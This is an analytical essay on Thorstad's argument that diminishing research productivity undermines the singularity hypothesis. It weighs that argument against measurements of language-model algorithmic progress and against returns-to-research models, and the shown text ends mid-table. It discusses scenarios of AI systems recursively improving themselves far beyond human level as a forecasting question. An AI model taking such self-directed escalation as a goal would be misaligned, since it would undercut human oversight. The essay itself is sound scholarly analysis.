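# Measured algorithmic progress in language models and Thorstad's diminishing-returns objection to the singularity

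## Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better systems, which design better ones in turn, until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in a 1965 article, where he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Many people now call this the singularity. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom wrote the leading defences of the idea, Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010) and Bostrom in the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

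Whether an intelligence explosion would happen depends partly on how hard it is to keep finding improvements. Economists who study innovation have found that in many fields each further step takes more research than the last. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses that finding to argue against Chalmers and Bostrom. Other researchers have measured rapid improvement in the algorithms behind language models. That speed does not by itself refute Thorstad, because his premise is about how much research each improvement takes.

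### What the hypothesis claims

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad takes the structure of his definition from a 2012 anthology edited by Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad argues against, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows because the agents improve themselves. The discontinuity is that the world's fate comes to depend on machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. Some advocates specify two or three orders of magnitude, and Chalmers describes a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

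Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth in intelligence that the singularity hypothesis predicts.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 1, 2, 3, 4. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, so the doubling time stays fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

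These differences are large in practice. Something that grows exponentially at 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and something that doubles every two years needs twenty. In the hyperbolic model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A short equation reproduces those figures. Let *I* be the machine's intelligence, starting at 1. Outside researchers supply a constant effort that would by itself double *I* every 18 months. The machine adds an effort of its own, equal to theirs at the start and rising in proportion to *I*. Then

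d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*, with *k* = (ln 2)/18 per month.

The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the next three take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the infinite series of doublings fits into a year and a half. No real quantity becomes infinite, but a defender of the model has to believe that something like this curve holds long enough for machines to far surpass people.

Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since the amount added each year keeps rising, but not in proportional terms, which is how people normally quote growth rates. Thorstad's summary of the singularity hypothesis is a little loose on this point, because it allows for prolonged exponential growth as well as hyperbolic growth. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Jacob Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said that accelerating growth typically means hyperbolic growth, and he treated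 milder predictions as a separate claim that needs its own discussion.

Thorstad also requires the growth to be sustained, because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model, a hyperbola fitted to the trend, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect a plateau of around 11 billion by 2100.

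### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow in this way. The most relevant here is that discoveries become harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch in shallow water, but the remaining ones are shrewder and deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks. He writes that many social scientists think nearly all research gets harder like this beyond some point.

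Thorstad argues that "research productivity" falls as ideas get harder to find, but he defines it as the amount of research input needed to produce a fixed output, which rises. A footnote in the same paper correctly describes it as the rate at which fixed inputs produce gains in machine intelligence. Economists likewise divide output by input, so that research productivity is the proportional improvement per unit of research effort. The slip does not weaken his argument, but it can confuse readers who compare his text with the economics he cites.

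Thorstad's evidence comes from three industries. In the 1950s, drug companies won US regulatory approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending; in the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent while growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15 percent, so a dollar of research bought roughly half as much yield growth at the end of the period as at the start. Thorstad's explanation is that earlier researchers had already found the easy improvements, not that later ones were lazy or badly trained.

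The third industry is computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report, that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their method is a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

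Chip density grew about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century while the number of researchers rose eighteen-fold, so research productivity must have fallen eighteen-fold. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that productivity fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent for seed yields. For the US economy as a whole, they found that it had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort rose 23-fold.

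These economists count a new idea as a proportional improvement, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A field's research productivity can therefore fall even while its products improve by a larger absolute amount every year, as happened with chips.

Chips are the only part of computing for which Thorstad offers a measurement of research productivity. He asks whether improving artificial agents might be an exception to the general pattern of diminishing returns, and he answers with Moore's law. But making transistors smaller is a different research problem from finding better ways to train a neural network, and he cites no estimate of how much effort successive improvements in AI algorithms have required. Because so many fields show diminishing returns,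 it is reasonable to infer from drugs, crops and chips that algorithms do too, but that inference could still be wrong.

Thorstad argues that diminishing returns would affect AI researchers as well as human ones, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher, human or artificial, makes the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for everybody. He sees "a sliver of truth" in the suggestion that AI researchers might escape the problem, since human research slows partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and machines handle large stocks of knowledge well. He also grants that artificial researchers may be smarter, faster and better at remembering. But those advantages raise the amount of research effort, while his premise concerns how much a given amount of effort yields. Several advocates of explosive growth accept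 the premise too. Thorstad notes that Tom Davidson and David Roodman build diminishing research productivity into their own models.

Finally, Thorstad argues that even "a relatively small rate" of decline in research productivity compounds into a very large decline over many cycles of self-improvement. Falling productivity may do little to stop research that goes a short way beyond current knowledge, but the singularity hypothesis requires improvement across many orders of magnitude. Suppose each cycle cuts research productivity by 5 percent. After fifty cycles, about 8 percent of the original productivity is left, and after a hundred, about 0.6 percent. How much this slows progress depends on how much research effort has grown in the meantime.

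Thorstad thinks the productivity of AI research will fall at some stage, but he gives no figure for how fast, and he concedes in the published paper that it may at first stay constant or rise. He does not call the returns sharply diminishing. "Declining sharply" is how Bloom and colleagues describe research productivity in the industries they studied. A forum summary by Nicholas Kruus, *Summary*, mentions "rapidly diminishing returns" in drug and agricultural research and then adds that AI will likely be no exception, so readers could easily assume that Thorstad expects a rapid decline in AI too, although Kruus also reports the point about small rates. The earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, lacks the concession and also describes the growth assumptions more strongly, as "implausible" rather than "undersupported", the word in the published abstract.

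### A burden of proof

Thorstad gives four other reasons. First, an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, requires extraordinary evidence. Second, a single bottleneck, meaning one component that is hard to speed up, can hold back the whole process. Third, limited resources and the laws of physics will close off some routes to improvement. Fourth, intelligence appears to grow more slowly than underlying quantities such as processing speed, so explosive growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in those quantities.

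Together, the five arguments place a burden on advocates of the singularity hypothesis, though none is supposed to show that a singularity is impossible. In the rest of the paper, Thorstad argues that the two leading philosophical defences do not meet this burden. In May 2024, in the discussion under another forum summary, Harris (2024), *Summary*, he wrote that the paper does not treat diminishing returns as a decisive obstacle, because an advocate can always strengthen the growth assumptions to compensate. He asks advocates for a strong argument for doing so.

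Thorstad's argument depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof at the outset. One commenter on Kruus's post cited work by Roodman in which the world economy's growth over the very long run looks hyperbolic, and thought it hardly extraordinary to expect that pattern to continue. Thorstad rejects that reading of history. Replying to a similar claim under Harris's summary, he said that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, meaning that the proportional growth rate is constant. Another commenter there asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy him. In the paper, Thorstad answers this only in general terms, writing that advocates owe "many excellent reasons" for thinking that their growth rates describe the real future of AI.

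Chalmers's defence rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation of machines can improve on itself by at least as large a factor as the last one did. Chalmers says that diminishing returns are "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle". In his example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains compound to a total of about 21 percent, however many generations follow. He answers that the gap in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

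Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. The first is that Turing is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. The second is that the example conflates intelligence with the capacity to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's advantage as a designer was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. Both objections to the example seem right. Chalmers can reply that he needs the thesis to hold only for a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, as long as they add up to superintelligence, but the Turing example gives little support even for that.

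Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He writes the rate of change of intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to produce one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that a machine's optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*. Bostrom supports this last assumption by citing Moore's law and software advances. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, then recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*.

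Thorstad replies that the history contains neither half of that condition. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. And the effort was nowhere near constant, as the eighteen-fold rise in research per doubling shows. (Bostrom has other grounds for expecting low recalcitrance, such as a single clever software insight. Thorstad finds them either plausible but too modest to produce an explosion, or restatements of the hope that one will occur.)

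The objection about effort is weaker than Thorstad suggests. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware gains has been increasing, which is true of the effort per doubling, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. Each doubling in the 2010s took roughly 18 times the effort of one in the 1970s but added vastly more transistors to a chip, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously, though more slowly than Bostrom assumed. The case against Bostrom therefore depends mostly on Thorstad's other point, that a count of transistors is a poor measure of intelligence.

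## How fast language-model algorithms have improved

Thorstad's evidence on computing is about transistors. The best-known measurement of progress in AI algorithms is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI and at MIT. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

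### From test scores to a halving time

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models on three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection made up largely of newspaper text. Most results came from about 200 published papers, and the team tested 25 models itself. The method needs each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and amount of training text, and only about 231 models had all four. In the main analysis, they kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

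They start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and of its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became, and the other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite text. The remaining letters are constants.

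To bring in algorithms, Ho and colleagues replace *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

effective *N* = *N* × exp(*p*(*Y* − *Y*₀)), effective *D* = *D* × exp(*q*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

A model from 2020 then performs as though it were larger, and had read more, than a 2015 model with the same *N* and *D*. Fitting the equation to the data gives the rates *p* and *q*. Since training compute is roughly 6*ND*, the two rates add, and effective compute doubles every

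*T* = (ln 2)/(*p* + *q*) years.

For example, if effective data doubled every 10 months and effective parameters every 30, effective compute would double every 7.5 months. Doubling effective compute on the same hardware means halving the hardware needed for the same performance, so *T* is also the time that requirement takes to halve.

The team compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the estimates across versions gives 7.5 months, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22. (This interval is labelled 90 percent in the abstract and 95 percent in the body of the paper.) In the first preprint, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues had reported an interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval has since more than doubled in width, but the headline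 of "approximately every 8 months" stayed the same, and Epoch AI's web summary still gives the older interval.

A 7.5-month halving time means that the compute requirement falls about threefold a year. The wider interval corresponds to a fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, a range that includes most of the later estimates people cite against this one.

### What nine years add up to

Ho and colleagues extrapolate that, between 2014 and 2023, better pre-training algorithms improved performance by the same amount as 22,000 times more compute would have. This figure uses a halving time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. It is very sensitive to the halving time. Their preferred 6.1 months would give a factor of more than 200,000, and 22 months would give a factor of 30.

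Physical compute grew by more, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. According to the text, training compute doubled roughly every six months and grew about a million-fold, which brings the growth in effective compute to 22-billion-fold. The chart shows physical compute growing 17-million-fold. Doubling every six months for nine years would give only about 260,000-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 56 percent of the total growth with the smallest of these figures and 62 percent with the largest. At a halving time of 6.1 months, though, algorithms would have improved about as fast as compute that doubles every six months.

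No comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain, let alone a 22,000-fold one. This is partly unavoidable, because hardly anyone in the early years trained a model with enormous amounts of compute that a later model could match with far less. But the extrapolation also assumes that an innovation saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues warn is probably false. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

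The equation also assumes a constant exponential rate, so it cannot reveal a gradual slowdown. As a cruder check, the team let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying several cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for the cutoff at the start of 2017. They describe the test as statistically under-powered. They also leave out post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, such as teaching it to reason through a problem before answering.

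The relative contribution of algorithms fell over the period. Ho and colleagues compared pairs of well-known models and divided the improvement among its sources using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Algorithms account for about 44 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM (a recurrent network with a better memory). They account for about 13 percent between a 2018 Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and DeepMind's Gopher in 2021. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate and still account for a smaller share of progress if spending on compute rises sharply. Ho and colleagues favour this explanation over diminishing returns, since their before-and-after test shows no slowdown after the Transformer was introduced.

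### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the inventions behind the gains, which a curve fitted to published results does not identify. They took a small Transformer, changed one modern component at a time back to an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word positions and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training). Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold at this scale, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Including published estimates for things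 they did not test, such as better training text, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss threshold to 29-fold at a harder one. But a Transformer without the post-2017 components improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one. To see why the rate matters, suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to *C*^−*s* for an LSTM and *C*^−*t* for a Transformer, where *C* is compute and *t* is larger than *s*. To match a Transformer that used *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(*t*/*s*). The Transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to *C*^(*t*/*s* − 1), which grows as developers use more compute, even without new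 algorithms.

They identify one other scale-dependent improvement, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any additional compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Following the older advice wasted little compute in small models and considerably more in large ones.

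Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 compute budget, and attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla rebalancing and 2.6-fold to everything else, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

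The measured rate also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network runs for each token, and let compute grow every year. The efficiency of these models rises about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. Steve Byrnes (2026) makes the same point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with a hypothetical in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up until 2025. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold in that time, Byrnes argues, Ho's method would count it as tenfold algorithmic progress, even though no algorithm changed during the scaling. A commenter replied that the dataset contains later models of many sizes, which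 should let the fit separate date from size. But later models also tended to be larger, which Ho and colleagues themselves list as a difficulty.

The evidence for scale-dependence is good, but the 88 percent figure is much less certain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the 352-fold gain assumes that a trend continues for five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 reassessment for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, first author on the original measurement, discusses a reconstruction that gives a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. The latest version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives only 3,360-fold. Even the remaining gap, which they put at 6.5-fold, depends on the start date. They treat 22,000-fold as the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues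 calculated it from 2014, and eleven years at the same halving time would give about 200,000-fold.

Ho's original data do not settle the matter either. His team tried versions of the equation in which the exponents α and β change over time, which is one way for gains to depend on scale, and these fitted almost as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the constant-rate model as conclusively refuted, which seems too strong. It also includes a helpful extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stops growing if compute does.

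### Newer estimates and why they disagree

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues replaced loss with a single capability score calculated from 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much the score rises with compute within families of models that share a training recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The compute needed to reach a given score falls an estimated fourfold a year using the second family and 20-fold using the third. The team left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, and assumed that progress does not depend on scale.

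Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on one exam-style benchmark, MMLU-Pro. They separated the effect of compute from progress shared across the field, advantages of particular developers, and peculiarities of individual models. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. At the frontier, 80 to 90 percent of performance differences came from compute.

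They also measured the training compute of the smallest model that could pass a fixed, low score. Over the same data, it fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included, compared with a 7.5-fold improvement for typical models. Some of that spread comes from differences between individual models rather than general progress. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times more out of their compute than models near the bottom.

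In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), Aaron Scher took several capability levels and, for each, drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives progress of about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. The slopes for individual levels run from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest rests on six models over seven months. The median is the safer figure because a few extreme slopes cannot move it much. One commenter thought results this erratic showed that the method was unreliable. Scher answered that they only rule out confidence in a particular number, and gave a personal estimate of 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

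Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match what a frontier model has already done. They can train on the frontier model's outputs, and they know in advance that the goal is reachable. Scher distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, where developers have neither advantage.

Byrnes's estimate is by far the lowest. It covers only the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture and the optimizer. Byrnes thinks this has improved less than tenfold since 2018 beyond a well-tuned Transformer, or about 30 percent a year, and counts better data, longer context windows, hardware-specific tuning and new kinds of post-training separately. As a check, Byrnes cites nanochat, a recent project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. That is a 600-fold saving in seven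 years. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience of training language models, guesses that it could be sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific tuning and eightfold from better data. Another commenter listed many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer that may give a twofold improvement by itself. One of that paper's authors replied that these techniques fall outside the period it covers.

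| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, measured by loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Identified innovations, extrapolated to frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, many benchmarks, no distilled models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, one benchmark | a little over 3-fold |
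| Scher | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted) |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, beyond the Transformer | under 1.4-fold |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Ho's 2024 measurement uses loss on fixed texts, which better training data improve only a little. Benchmark scores improve much more when the training data resemble the test. In the 2026 reassessment, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their architectures are not very different. He suspects that better data account for most of the recent gains, which would make "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer. His best guess for the overall rate of improvement, including data and post-training,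 is still about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

Some trend lines also rest on only two or three models, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used and benchmarks go out of date within a few years. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could badly distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating, but still thinks "several times per year" is about right because quite different methods all give estimates in that range.

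Policy documents give very different estimates of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year for algorithms, compared with about 5-fold for training compute in the largest models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold a year for algorithms. The high end is relevant to the paper's concern about how soon others could train a dangerous model on little hardware.

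The high end is much less relevant to an intelligence explosion, because a system improving itself at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is mainly interested in inference (running a finished model), because the same chips can run more automated researchers if inference takes less compute. He pools one estimate for inference with three for training and gets an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

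## Whether rapid progress refutes diminishing research productivity

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but this does not by itself refute Thorstad's claim that research productivity is diminishing. They measured how fast algorithms improved, not how much research effort the improvements took. Progress that fast could mean that easy discoveries remain, but a field can also keep up a fast pace by hiring more researchers, as the chip industry did.

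A steady pace in a growing field would support Thorstad's premise. Suppose the number of researchers doubles in a year. If research productivity stayed constant, the rate of progress would double too, and the halving time would drop from eight months to four. If the halving time stayed near eight months, research productivity would have fallen by about half.

### The law of motion

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that relates progress to effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

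d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of the technology, which for AI means the useful work a system gets from a unit of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves. *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvement gets as *A* rises. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the special case in which β is 0 and λ is 1, so proportional gains do not get harder as *A* rises.

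Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

If λ is 1, research productivity (the growth rate divided by *R*) is δ × *A*^(−β), which falls as efficiency rises if β is positive. In these terms, Thorstad's premise is that β is positive, at least after some point.

Now suppose that efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates. The left side of the last equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well. That can happen only if the push from growing effort, λ times its growth rate, exactly offsets the drag from rising difficulty, β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

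*r* = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort.

The returns to research effort, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative and current effort grow at the same rate, so either can be used. The easiest way to calculate *r* is to divide the number of efficiency doublings by the number of effort doublings over the same period.

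### Acceleration with falling productivity

Suppose next that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and assume for now that doubling their efficiency doubles the research effort. This is a strong assumption, since twice as many copies of an AI system may not be worth twice as many researchers. Effort is then *R* = *cA*, where *c* stands for the chips, and the growth rate becomes

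growth rate = δ × *c*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, or equivalently *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with *A* and growth is hyperbolic. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, progress continues at an ever lower proportional rate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains the same threshold in less technical terms. Ord (2026) also derives it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, so his values are not interchangeable with those here. He notes that the jump straight from exponential to hyperbolic growth depends on the form of the equation. If d*A*/d*t* were proportional to *A* × ln *A*, the growth rate would keep rising, but *A* would not reach infinity at a finite date.

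So research productivity can fall while progress accelerates, as long as β lies between 0 and λ. For example, a halving time of eight months means 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year, or about 2.8-fold growth. The figures for research effort here are invented. If effort grew 50 percent a year, or 0.58 doublings, *r* would be about 2.6. If it grew fourfold a year, or two doublings, *r* would be 0.75. Research productivity would fall by a third each year in the first case and by three quarters in the second.

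The observed rate of algorithmic progress is the same in both cases, but they diverge once AI takes over the research. If λ is 1 and *r* is 2.6, each doubling of efficiency lowers research productivity by about a quarter but doubles research effort, so the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. If *r* is instead 0.75, each doubling lowers productivity by 60 percent, which the doubled effort cannot fully offset, so the next doubling takes 26 percent longer.

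The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's point that small declines compound. If research productivity falls by 5 percent per cycle, progress does not slow as long as each cycle also raises research effort by at least 5.3 percent, or about 170-fold over a hundred cycles. That increase is large, but the singularity hypothesis predicts much larger increases in what machines can do.

In Thorstad's own example from computing, *r* is well above the threshold. Over the period Harris gives, 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings, so *r* was about 5. Each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If each doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the research effort on chips, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity.

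Denser chips did not supply chip designers in that way, so the calculation does not mean that the industry was ever close to an explosion. It also gives no value of *r* for AI algorithms. It does show that a large fall in research productivity is compatible with returns high enough for acceleration, since the *r* for chips is far above the threshold. Research productivity also fell dramatically in the US economy as a whole, but there the estimate from Bloom and colleagues' data corresponds to an *r* of about 0.32, which is far below the threshold.

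### Sevilla's objection

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a co-author of the 2024 measurement, commented on Harris's summary in May 2024. Sevilla, who had read only the summary, thought Thorstad was conflating a fast takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. He objected that hyperbolic growth can arise even when returns to innovation diminish strongly. Thorstad replied that advocates can always strengthen their growth assumptions but need a strong argument for doing so.

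Two days later, Sevilla offered an argument from economics. Standard growth models assume that ideas get harder to find, but they still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. (Sevilla credited Romer's Nobel-winning model, but the assumption of diminishing returns comes from Jones.) Thorstad answered that his paper was about the technological singularity, not the economic singularity, which he described as a fringe view among economists. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, did not see the distinction, because economists generally think that technological innovation is the main cause of long-run growth.

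Sevilla is right about the logic. A commenter under Kruus's summary had made a similar argument, that AI research output can grow faster than the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad can fairly reply that a possibility is not evidence, but his reply also makes the advocate's choice of growth assumptions sound more arbitrary than it is. They must be strong enough that *r* exceeds 1, and researchers can try to measure *r*. Sevilla's economic version also has an easier condition to meet than a software intelligence explosion, because growing output can pay for more chips. Epoch AI describes the conditions for explosive growth from software alone as considerably stronger.

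### Estimates of the returns

The best data come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publish how much each new version improves its playing strength. They converted those gains into equivalent extra computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day to check proposed changes. With 255 data points, they estimated an *r* of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the difference is not statistically significant.

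Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of the number of tests (23 percent) suggests an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. This shortcut is exact only when growth is steady. The law of motion implies that it overstates *r* when the growth rate of efficiency is falling and understates it when that rate is rising. In the extreme case, a team that never grows still improves its product for a while, and dividing by zero growth in effort makes the returns look infinite.

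For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, so they combined that single figure with deliberately vague prior assumptions. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median *r* | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
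| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

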